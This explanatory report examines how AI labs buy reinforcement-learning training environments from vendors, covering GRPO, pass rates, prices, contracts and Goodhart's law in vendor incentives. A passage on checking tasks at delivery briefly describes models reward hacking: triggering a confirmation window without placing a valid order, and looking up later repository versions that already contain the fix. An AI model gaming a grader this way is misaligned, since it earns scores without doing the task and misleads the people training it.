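# Vendor Incentives and Goodhart's Law in the Agent Training Environments That AI Labs Buy

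## What do AI labs buy when they buy training environments?

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a user's behalf by clicking through websites, editing files, calling software tools and sending messages. The companies that train these models, called labs in this report, teach them much of this by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior behind the better scores more likely. The model makes these attempts in a training environment, and labs buy many of these environments, along with the tasks, from outside companies called vendors. A typical purchase is a working imitation of an office program and a batch of tasks to do in it, each with its own means of grading.

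Vendors get paid when a lab accepts their tasks. Labs want tasks that are hard for current models and that a machine can grade, but neither property guarantees that a task resembles anything users will ask for. This raises a concern about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. Vendors may get better at passing the acceptance tests while their tasks drift away from what users need. Most purchased environments are private, so this concern is hard to confirm or dismiss.

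### How a model learns from tasks

An environment is the simulated software or workspace in which the agent acts during training. A task is an instruction given in an environment, together with its grader: the program, test suite or model with a rubric that turns an attempt into a score. One complete attempt is a rollout. (The trade uses these words more loosely. Barber and Denain, in a study for the research institute Epoch AI, note that some people call a single container with one coding problem an environment, while others mean a whole collection.)

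Surge AI, one of the larger vendors, has published a fairly full account of a training run on its own product. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated support department at an invented retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records (customers, orders, tickets, warranty rules) and 23 tools for reading and changing them. The environment ships as a Docker container, a sealed package of software that starts in the same state every time. For each task, the training system started 16 containers and let the model attempt the task once in each. After each attempt, a second language model checked the final response against criteria written by an expert, such as identifying a power supply as too weak for the graphics card. The score was the share of criteria met.

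The training step then compares the 16 scores with one another. Surge used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in its standard form gives each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the steps in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all 16 rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even from a carefully written task.

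For that reason buyers care about the pass rate, the share of a given model's rollouts on a task that the grader marks as successful. A related number, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. If the rollouts are independent and the pass rate is p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a task with a pass rate of 5% has a pass@16 of about 56%. The formula doesn't work for a pass rate averaged over many tasks. On Toolathlon, an outside test of tool use, Surge's trained model passed 25.6% of tasks in an average run and 35.2% in at least one of three runs. Applying the formula to the average would give 59%, which is too high because the failures were concentrated on the same tasks.

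Surge trained GLM 4.6, a large model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, once on each of 1,000 tasks. The share of 150 held-back tasks that the model passed rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Passing a task required meeting every criterion, though the training score gave partial credit. These are a vendor's results on its own product. Surge did not train the model on a cruder version of the environment for comparison, so nobody can tell from this run which features of the tasks caused the improvement.

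### One task from end to end

Purchased tasks seldom become public, so the closest substitute is a benchmark with similar tasks. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 tasks in Salesforce, a widely used program for tracking customers and deals, written after interviews with people who work in it. In one task, which concerns an entry named Cloud Software Deal, the agent must schedule a meeting with the client about the implementation timeline and move the deal to the stage "Value Proposition".

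The environment is a Salesforce account that a setup script has filled with the records needed for the task. The agent looks at the screen, finds the deal, creates the meeting and changes the stage. When the agent stops, a rule-based grader queries the account through Salesforce's APIs to check whether the records are correct. The grader returns a pass or a fail, plus partial credit for milestones the agent reached.

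The quality of such a grader depends on how much it checks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, another Salesforce benchmark, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe an agent that processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its tool calls and their order all passed, and only a check of the final records caught that the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. For four systems they examined closely, grading the reply alone overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. The Surge grader described above also reads only the final response, although its criteria refer to facts in the records.

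Dai and colleagues worked in real Salesforce developer accounts, and their trouble resetting them helps explain why vendors sell clones. A container restarts in a clean state, but to restore a live account, the team had to compare its settings with a snapshot and revert whatever the agent had changed. Live sites can also change after a grader is written. In *RL Environments are Worthless*, Chakra Labs gives the example of the delivery service DoorDash, whose stores and menus change so often that a grader written today may reject a correct answer next month.

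Each task then has to pass checks before it is accepted. For SCUBA, human annotators completed each task by hand, which confirmed that it was possible and tested whether the grader's result matched a person's judgment. Banerjee and colleagues ran a reference solution from a fresh copy of the environment. In a commercial sale, somebody also has to run a current model on the task and count its successes. One founder told Barber and Denain that zero successes may mean the task is infeasible, unless a second annotator has solved it blind. Private contracts determine who runs each check and what happens to a rejected task.

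### Sellers and buyers

Much of the public knowledge of this market comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups, leading labs and neolabs (newer, smaller labs). Nine spoke with them on calls and nine answered in writing. Four more people checked the findings for plausibility. The interviewees are anonymous, and Barber and Denain describe their report as informal, so its numbers are best read as insiders' estimates.

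The newest sellers are startups that make only training environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of them in January 2026 in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some have since raised more money, including Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million in July. Its investors include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as the venture firms Wing VC and 8VC, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

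They compete with Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, much larger companies that used to sell human-labeled data. One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said of these companies that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project with experts faster than a lab could hire them. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Those totals cover all of Mercor's work, with no separate figure for environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a financial document. According to that account, about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from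 developers of foundation models, and about two-thirds of revenue went to the contractors who do the work.

Labs also build environments themselves. This lets them avoid paying the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential, and in a field like AI research they already employ the experts. One founder reported "substantially more in-housing" recently. The remaining source is product companies. A company like Salesforce or Slack knows the quirks of its own software better than any imitator does. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe, though they only infer that the partners help to create environments or tasks.

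Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and requires most of them to follow its technical framework. They say OpenAI spends more in total with fewer vendors, and Google DeepMind leaves purchases to individual research teams. ChinaTalk reported in November 2026 that Chinese labs also buy environments, sometimes the same products that American labs have bought. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) shows that the figure cited for this trade, about $500 million a year, covers all kinds of data services, not just environments.

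Estimates of spending on environments alone are uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, though it may not have spent that much. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would fall well short of $1 billion. Wing has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious motive to understate the market's size.

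### Prices and contracts

Barber and Denain's prices date from about the start of 2026. Foody gave newer prices later that year, in a talk that Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; $20,000 is possible but rare | Barber and Denain, several interviewees |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000; $2,000 given as an example | Sequoia Capital |
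| Clone of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful clone of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, one interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain, two founders |
| A whole contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

Foody's range is wider at both ends than the older one, but his example falls at the top of the older range, so the newer figures don't clearly show that the usual price has changed. In November, ChinaTalk repeated the four- to fivefold premium for exclusivity, perhaps from the same interviews. Labor accounts for much of the cost of a task. In Foody's illustration, an expert spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour, which costs the vendor $1,500 before any margin.

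He described three forms of contract. Most often, the customer orders custom tasks of a certain kind and pays for each one. The customer can also license a ready-made dataset that the vendor sells to others too, which neolabs tend to prefer. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* is a catalogue of such datasets, which Scale AI promises to deliver within weeks. A few customers hire the experts by the hour and organize the work themselves.

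Labs can spend very large sums on the first form. Foody said certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At his example price of $2,000 per task, that would be $100 million a month from one customer. His host put the company's entire run rate at about $2 billion a year, or some $167 million a month, so either orders of that size must be exceptional or the price per task must be a good deal lower.

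Chakra Labs maintains that AI labs want tasks, and that the simulation is worth little to them except as a way to deliver those tasks. Chakra sells tasks, so it has an interest in saying this, but the economics of office software also support the claim. A single clone can host hundreds of tasks, and at $1,000 each, 300 tasks cost as much as the most expensive clone in the table. Coding is different because a code repository is cheap to set up and a coding environment often holds only one task.

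### What a lab can check at delivery

Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that the most important quality of a task is resistance to reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. They also wanted tasks to be hard but not impossible. Some wanted a spread of difficulty across a batch, and skills that recur across tasks. Chakra Labs' four criteria are that a task should be difficult, realistic, reliably verifiable and hard to hack. Foody reduces quality to realism and the accuracy of the grader.

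A lab can measure some of these properties far better than others on the day of delivery. Difficulty is easy to measure. The lab runs a current model on the task a set number of times, counts the passes and compares the result with the range it wants. This takes no expert judgment, and both buyer and seller can reproduce the number. Difficulty is also a good selling point. Scale AI, for example, advertises that it selects tasks that the best models still fail.

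A lab can measure part of a grader's reliability by running it twice on the same rollout to see whether the score changes, and by confirming that a reference solution passes. Finding out whether the grader also scores unforeseen solutions correctly takes more work. Foody said Mercor does this by producing ten rollouts and having people and software check the scores. A grading error that affects one rollout in twenty would be absent from a sample that small about 60% of the time.

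A lab can find ways to hack a grader's reward, but it cannot certify that there are none. Chakra Labs imagines a food-ordering task whose grader checks only whether a confirmation window appeared. The model may learn to trigger windows without placing a valid order. In coding tasks, models have looked up later versions of the repository, where the fix already exists. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against such tricks. Training is also a much longer search for exploits than any inspection, because the update reinforces every rollout that happens to find one.

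Realism is the hardest quality to quantify. Chakra Labs uses the word to mean that the tasks match what users will ultimately do. For a whole batch of tasks, this is representativeness, or how closely the tasks match what users ask agents to do in kind, frequency and conditions. To measure it, a lab would need a record of what its users do and a way to compare the batch with that record. Some companies have data of this kind. Kourabi and Patel remark that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its office programs, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, can use its users' data to build tasks. A vendor without such a product has to rely on experts' judgment. For one legal environment, Mercor had lawyers from large firms outline a project they had worked on, then built the emails and files around it. This method can make a single task convincing in every detail, but it doesn't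 show how often people need that task done.

Barber and Denain do not report realism as a separate priority. It comes up indirectly, when one lab researcher complains about buggy clones of websites and another wants task writers who know how people actually use the tools. Eighteen informal interviews cannot establish that buyers neglect realism. Buyers may take it for granted, or the interviews may have focused on other topics.

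Vendors often cannot see how labs use their tasks after the sale. Labs use them mainly for reinforcement learning (one startup employee estimated that requests for this were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks), but also to test models and to produce successful rollouts for other models to imitate. Imitation needs one good rollout, while reinforcement learning needs a trustworthy grader and a mixture of success and failure. A founder told Barber and Denain that the question of how customers divide their environments between these two uses "would be pretty hard to answer".

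Some vendors know more than others about what to build. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic has sometimes given new suppliers tips on building environments. Surge trained a model on its own environment. Foody says that Mercor works backwards from the leaderboard position a customer wants, which gives Mercor a definite goal, though that goal is a benchmark score.

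## Why might a vendor serve the buyer's acceptance tests better than the user?

The worry about vendors rests on four premises:

1. A vendor learns what users need only through a series of stand-ins, and each of them can leave part of the need out.
2. The lab pays for tasks that meet its acceptance criteria (the tests a delivered task must pass), and these capture difficulty and gradability better than they capture representativeness.
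3. The hours a vendor spends on passing those tests come out of the hours it could spend finding out what users do.
4. Nothing else gives the vendor an equally strong reason to find out.

If all four conditions hold, a vendor that wants to make money will gradually come to serve the tests better than the user, even if everyone who works there is honest. But some of the conditions are much less certain than others, and how well they hold depends on the field.

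### From a user's need to a contractor's pay

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a lab that wants its model to make clearer and better-looking slides. The lab asks a vendor for a clone of PowerPoint, and the vendor hires consultants and designers to write the grading rubric. The table follows a similar order, with invented details, from the user to the contractor.

| Stage | In the slide example | What can get lost on the way there |
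|---|---|---|
| User's need | A manager must turn a messy folder of notes into ten slides that win approval for a budget | |
| Lab's product goal | The model should make better slides | The messy folder and the audience |
| Benchmark or skill to raise | A score on a set of slide-making tasks | Whatever is hard to score, such as whether the slides persuade anyone |
| Written specification | 300 tasks in a PowerPoint clone, with rubrics and a target pass rate | Requests nobody thought to list, and how common each one is |
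| Vendor's internal quota | 25 finished tasks per team each week | Time to look into doubts |
| Contractor's pay | A fixed sum per task, with a time limit | Care beyond what a reviewer will notice |

Even a carefully built benchmark represents real work imperfectly. OpenAI built GDPval, a set of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, with experts who averaged 14 years of experience. Kourabi and Patel call it the best example of a shift toward testing real-world usefulness, but find it skewed toward unusually specific digital work. Sean Cai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* (2026), goes further and dismisses both GDPval and Mercor's benchmark APEX as unrealistic. Cai gives no measurements, and offers to evaluate vendors' data for them, which creates a commercial incentive to rate that data poorly.

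Cai also says that when researchers ask for records of real work, such as a replay of everything an accountant did on screen, vendors hire experts to produce similar material in made-up settings and sell it under the same description. Some labs have set up special teams to handle these purchases, but Cai says this adds friction because the researcher who knows what the model needs no longer talks to the vendor directly.

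At one vendor, the quota also seems to have affected which tasks staff built. A former employee who posts on X as Utah teapot recalls that staff could mark an environment as bugged, but the company strongly discouraged it because it reduced volume. Staff instead looked for the parts of the software that worked and built scenarios around them. This is one anonymous account of an unnamed company, but if it is accurate, some tasks existed because part of a clone happened to work, regardless of what users wanted to do there.

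bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who worked as a contractor for a leading AI lab through a talent platform. Partway through the project, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers lost their pay for any task that ran over. The article covers both judging model outputs and building environments, and she may have been doing the former. Either way, contractors on such terms have good reason to stop at the first version a reviewer will pass.

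Buyers are much closer to users when the tasks involve code. Researchers who order coding tasks write code all day, so they are users too and can tell when a task is silly. They don't have that experience with insurance claims or hospital billing.

Losing information about users along the chain would, by itself, lead a vendor to make random errors, with some tasks too tidy and others too messy. Tasks drift consistently in one direction only under a consistent pressure, which payment provides.

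### Paying for what the lab can measure

Labs consider value when they buy, but it seems to matter most in the choice of field. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs look for work that is both "valuable" and "quantifiable", and expected demand for tasks like filing expense reports to grow for that reason. A lab that has decided to buy accounting tasks must still decide which ones to accept. For that decision, interviewees cited a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Barber and Denain report no comparable threshold for realism. Some private contracts may require an accountant to approve every task, so the premise about acceptance criteria is likely but not proven.

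*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the effects of such a payment scheme when a buyer wants two kinds of effort from a supplier but can measure only one. (The "agent" in the title is the supplier, not an AI agent.) In one of the paper's examples, teachers paid by test scores may drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

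Call the measurable effort t₁ and the unmeasurable effort t₂. The buyer observes t₁ with some error and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measured unit. A higher α brings more t₁. It also reduces t₂ if the two are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other costlier to supply, as when both draw on the same working day. Leaving out a correction for risk, the best rate for the buyer is

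α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each effort is worth to the buyer. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the supplier's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort the supplier drops for each unit of measured effort added. So the buyer should pay what the extra measured effort is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured effort the supplier drops.

In the extreme case, the supplier finds an hour of one kind of work exactly as burdensome as an hour of the other, and any positive α leads it to put all its effort into the measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a home contractor whose work is worthless without attention to things nobody can measure. The homeowner does best to pay a flat wage. This only works because the contractor in their model is willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus and to divide it however the homeowner likes, and a startup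 with investors may be less willing to do so.

This example, with invented numbers, shows the same effect in task procurement. A lab pays $1,000 for each accepted task. For each draft, a vendor has four hours of work left that it has already paid for. It can spend them on hardening, which means revising the task until current models fail it often enough. That raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 70%. Or it can interview people who do the job, which doubles the task's value to users from 100 points to 200 but leaves the chance of acceptance at 50%.

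| Use of the four hours | Chance of acceptance | Expected revenue per draft | Value to users if accepted | Expected value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | $500 | 100 | 50 |
| Hardening | 70% | $700 | 100 | 70 |
| Interviews | 50% | $500 | 200 | 100 |

Interviews are better for users, but hardening earns the vendor $200 more. To close the gap, the lab would have to pay a $400 bonus for each accepted task that came out of interviews, since the vendor would collect it only half the time.

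Suppose the vendor's owner values realism enough to give up $150 per draft for it. At a price of $500 per task, hardening earns only $100 more than interviews, so the owner chooses interviews. At $1,000 the difference is $200, so the owner switches to hardening, and the lab gets less realistic tasks for twice the price.

The example holds only if the hours cost the vendor nothing. If the vendor had to buy them, hardening would pay for itself only at a rate below $50 an hour. At the $150 an hour in Foody's illustration, the vendor would do neither.

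The argument also assumes that interviews don't help with acceptance, which is its weakest point. They may help, because practitioners know where their work gets difficult. Halluminate, a startup with nine employees that sells environments for financial work, published a test in August of 88 tasks based on real private equity deals. Deal specialists wrote and checked the tasks. In one, according to Inc. Russia, the agent had to prepare changes to a contract from 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting minutes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. These are the vendor's own results, but the difficulty plausibly comes from the deals themselves.

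Whether making tasks harder crowds out making them realistic depends on how well models already do a field's ordinary work. Where models still fail at it, a vendor can find hard tasks by interviewing practitioners. The two kinds of effort are then complements, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, and paying for one encourages the other. If interviews raised the chance of acceptance to 75% in the example above, the vendor would choose them without any bonus. Where models mostly succeed, the vendor has to look for failures among unusual requests or invent them.

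Evidence for the theory comes from other industries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent ones where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory because employees usually work for weaker bonuses. Labs have also been moving some environment work in-house, but they haven't given bad incentives as a reason.

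### How a good measure goes bad

Vendors' incentives are only one reason an acceptance test can fail to reflect users' needs. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail to reflect a goal. It describes someone who cares about a goal G but can only act on a measure M, and who keeps everything for which M exceeds a threshold. A buyer who uses an acceptance test is in the same position.

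**Regressional Goodhart** comes from measurement error. If a measure M equals the goal G plus error, selecting for high M selects for both high G and upward error. Suppose a lab has a reviewer rate the realism of each task and keeps the top scorers. Some of those tasks will have made the cut because the reviewer overrated them. If realism and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a task rated 10 points above average is really only about 5 points above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to counter, since a buyer who knows the size of the error can discount the ratings.

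*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a proof that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores at the top of the range predict worse results. Difficulty may behave a little like this, because a broken grader can make an easy task look impossible. The proof doesn't carry over directly, though, because failure rates can't exceed 100%.

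**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among everyday office tasks, the harder ones are probably worth more, since companies pay experts to do them. Near the limit of what models can do, the quickest way to make tasks harder may be to add obstacles that don't occur in real offices. Cai gives the example of a front-end engineering job split into 200 steps. If the steps are contrived, the result measures the design of the environment rather than engineering. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. At that pace, what a lab learned about good tasks last year may not apply to the ones it is buying now.

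**Causal Goodhart** results from the buyer's own actions. Suppose a lab's best tasks have long rubrics because careful experts think of more things to check. The lab notices this and starts to require at least 20 criteria per task. Every vendor complies, so the lab can no longer use rubric length to judge how carefully the experts worked.

**Adversarial Goodhart** involves somebody whose goals differ from the buyer's. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Cai accuses large data companies of doing something similar by creating evaluations full of unrealistic tasks and then selling the data for doing better on them. According to Cai, if a new model already does well, the companies make the evaluation harder so that the customer still sees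 room for improvement. Cai says this works best on buyers who don't know the field, but documents no specific case.

Only the adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires a vendor to game the test knowingly. The other forms can occur even when every vendor is honestly trying to do good work, and a vendor can even respond to payment without planning to. For example, a vendor might employ two writers, one who likes hardening tasks and gets 70% of them accepted, and another who likes interviewing practitioners and gets 50% accepted. If they start with equal amounts of work and their manager divides each month's work in proportion to the tasks accepted the month before, the writer who hardens tasks will have 84% of the work after five reallocations. A lab that checked its vendors only for cheating would find nothing wrong, because nobody tried to fool it.

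### Reasons for a vendor to care about users

A vendor that expects to sell to the same lab again needs to protect its reputation. Most of the startups in Kourabi and Patel's survey have so few customers that losing one would be a disaster, so they have a strong reason to avoid any fault that a lab can trace to them before it signs the next contract.

Some faults in an environment become visible only after training. In *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and so writes from the buyer's side, lists the failures that make researchers throw an environment away. Some environments crash under light use, return data that is minutes out of date or keep traces of the previous attempt. Anyone who reads enough rollouts can spot these problems. Sample data that is too clean is harder to notice, because training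 runs smoothly and the model first meets typos and missing fields when it works for real users. By then the lab has combined tasks from many sources, and it could identify the vendor responsible only through an ablation (training with and without one batch).

In the earlier example, hardening brings in $60,000 more than interviews over 300 drafts. If the next contract would bring $300,000 in profit, realism pays off only if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 20 percentage points. When the lab can't trace a fault, realism doesn't raise that chance at all.

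The structure of the market has mixed effects on vendors' incentives. Kourabi and Patel describe website clones as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models, which leaves little repeat business on any one clone, although OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. They also think Anthropic wants many vendors so that the product becomes a commodity and prices fall. That makes a bad vendor easy to replace, but it also shrinks the future profits that a good reputation would protect. Halluminate says that four of the five large American labs with closed models are paying customers and that its annualized revenue from delivered and paid work exceeds $50 million. If that's right, it shows that labs are satisfied with what they can see, but it is much weaker evidence that users are well served.

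Another reply is that buyers ask for realism outright. In *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality*, Auriel warns vendors that tasks unconnected to paid work get thrown away. Auriel advises them to study labor statistics, learn what a typical day in the job looks like, and favor the part worth $200 an hour over the part worth $15. This is good evidence that at least some buyers care about realism. Their concern changes what vendors do if somebody at the lab can judge realism before paying, which is most likely in coding. Choosing tasks by economic value also doesn't ensure that they represent what users want from an agent, because the $200-an-hour part of a marketer's job may be the part marketers least want to hand over.

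A lab that can't judge how realistic a task is can still pay for evidence of where it came from. Cai reports that by January 2026 many top labs preferred raw data to finished environments because newer vendors' environments were so poor. Micro1, another data vendor, has since announced plans to spend $1 billion in a year on companies' internal records and resell them to AI developers. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, puts the price of a medium-sized company's records at $100,000 to $2 million. Micro1 sells some of these records as a simulation of the company frozen at a certain date. A buyer can check that emails are genuine far more easily than it can check that invented ones are typical. But genuine emails record what employees did, and users may ask agents to do something else.

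Vendors may also compete on quality. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize, which sells coding environments, make an economic case for this in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume that a model attempts a task 64 times, writes 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each time, and uses computing power worth $15 per million tokens. One training run then costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400, so a lab that saves a few hundred dollars on a bad task wastes far more on computing. They predicted that within about a year labs would choose quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task.

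The arithmetic gives labs a reason to care about quality, and Foody's example price of $2,000 is not far from the prediction, though his range starts at $50. But Erdil and colleagues use "quality" to mean that tasks are varied and give a strong training signal. A well-graded task that no user will need can add variety and give a strong signal, so competition on this kind of quality doesn't guarantee that the tasks represent users' work.

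Other vendors advertise realism. Turing has invented a pillow company called Cirrus Sleep, whose imaginary employees have salaries and personal lives, according to a report in The Atlantic summarized in WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*. The article also describes a simulated wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 documents. This competition helps users if buyers can tell a typical workplace from a merely vivid one. If they can't, a vendor that spends its hours on interviews earns $500 per draft while its rival earns $700, and it may go out of business before it can show that its approach is better.

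### What the vendor distorts and what the lab ordered

Some tasks are unrepresentative of what users need because the lab asked for them, and others because the vendor distorted the lab's order. One way to separate the two causes is to compare the vendor's tasks with those of an imaginary vendor that has unlimited time and no aim except to meet the specification. Any shortfall in the imaginary vendor's tasks comes from the lab's order, and any further shortfall in the real vendor's tasks comes from the vendor.

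When Mercor works backwards from a customer's leaderboard target, any gap between that leaderboard and users' needs comes from the customer's choice of target, no matter how faithfully Mercor pursues it. When Utah teapot's employer discouraged bug reports, the distortion clearly came from the vendor, unless the lab had agreed to accept broken software. The communications expert's case falls between these two, because her client cut the time per task, so any loss of care would have started with the buyer but shown up in the contractors' work.

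The distinction is less clear when the vendor helps decide what the lab orders. Cai thinks many researchers have money to explore but don't know what data they want, so vendors can persuade them. A vendor can propose a benchmark on which models do badly, persuade the lab to order tasks that improve the score, and then deliver exactly what the lab ordered. Cai sees large differences between buyers. Anthropic's focus on business customers has given it firm opinions about data and little interest in popular benchmarks, while many researchers at OpenAI treat purchases as experiments.

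A lab may also have good reasons to order tasks that don't mirror what users do. It may want the model to get extra practice at avoiding a rare but serious mistake, or to learn a skill that carries over to other work. In interviews with Barber and Denain, one interviewee thought demand for math tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said these are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. If labs are cutting back for that reason, they are judging tasks by their effects on the model, which no acceptance test at delivery can measure.

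## What happens when tasks are chosen because current models fail them?

It makes sense for labs to buy tasks that their models usually fail, because a model learns very little from a task it always passes. But models fail for many reasons. A model may pass 5% of its attempts at a task because the task requires careful reasoning over a long contract, or because the grader rejects correct answers, so a lab that chooses tasks by pass rate will buy some of both kinds.

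### Why failure is useful in training

Under GRPO, a model learns only from groups of rollouts with mixed scores. Suppose a model has a pass rate of p on some task and makes G independent attempts at it. The chance that all of them pass is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 |
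|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

A task that the model passes 98% of the time wastes as many groups as one it passes 2% of the time. Larger groups help in both cases but cost more. At Erdil and colleagues' price of $480 for 64 rollouts, a lab pays about $660 for each mixed group (one with both passes and failures) when the pass rate is 2%, and about $4,000 when it is 0.2%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a cutoff pass rate below which most groups provide no training signal. The cutoff is about 8.3% for groups of 8 and 1.1% for groups of 64.

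Training also uses up tasks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a simulation of 6,000 tasks with groups of 8, in which the share of wasted groups rises toward 100% as the model masters more tasks. Labs can partly offset this by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces uniform groups with fresh ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other methods, including one that predicts which tasks will produce uniform groups and skips them. Still, no such method can get much more out of a task the model has mastered, so a lab that keeps training needs a supply of harder tasks.

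### How hard a task has to be

Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a maximum pass rate as well as a minimum (2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts). One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Chakra Labs finds that labs expect a much lower maximum, a pass@5 below 30%. If Chakra uses pass@5 in its standard sense, and p is the model's pass rate on a single attempt, (1 − p)^5 must be above 0.7, so p must be below about 6.9%. A lab that combined this maximum with the interviewees' minimum would buy only tasks that its model fails 93 to 98% of the time. However, the figures may come from different labs, and Chakra's limit is for buying a task, while the 70% limit is for retiring one.

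The formula explains the minimum better than either maximum. A task with a pass rate of 70% produces mixed groups as often as one with a pass rate of 30%. Labs may drop the 70% task because its pass rate can rise by only 30 points. They may also want new tasks to stay useful through a whole training run, which would explain why the maximum at purchase is so low.

According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the lab gathered several million tasks from vendors, open-source collections and its own generators, then kept nearly one million of the "most difficult, high-quality" ones. Reflection defines difficulty relative to a particular model. A task is too hard if all or most of that model's rollouts score zero, and too easy if all or most get full marks. ChinaTalk also says that an environment's value depends partly on matching its difficulty to one model. This is hard for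 a vendor if the lab's newest model is private, because the vendor must then estimate difficulty with public models.

Small samples make the estimate worse. A model with a true pass rate of 10% on a task will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with a small language model and 1,023 math problems. They selected the problems with a pass rate of 10% or less, then repeated the selection with new rollouts. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the number of problems in both selections divided by the number in either was only 0.63 to 0.73. They projected that reaching 0.90 would take about 242 rollouts per problem.

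A lab that measures each task a few times and keeps the ones with low scores will keep some on which the model was merely unlucky, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A vendor could exploit this by resubmitting rejected tasks until their scores are low enough, though there is no public evidence that any vendor does. The rule requiring at least one success in 64 rollouts is also noisy. A task with a true pass rate of 0.5%, well below the usual minimum, would satisfy it 27% of the time.

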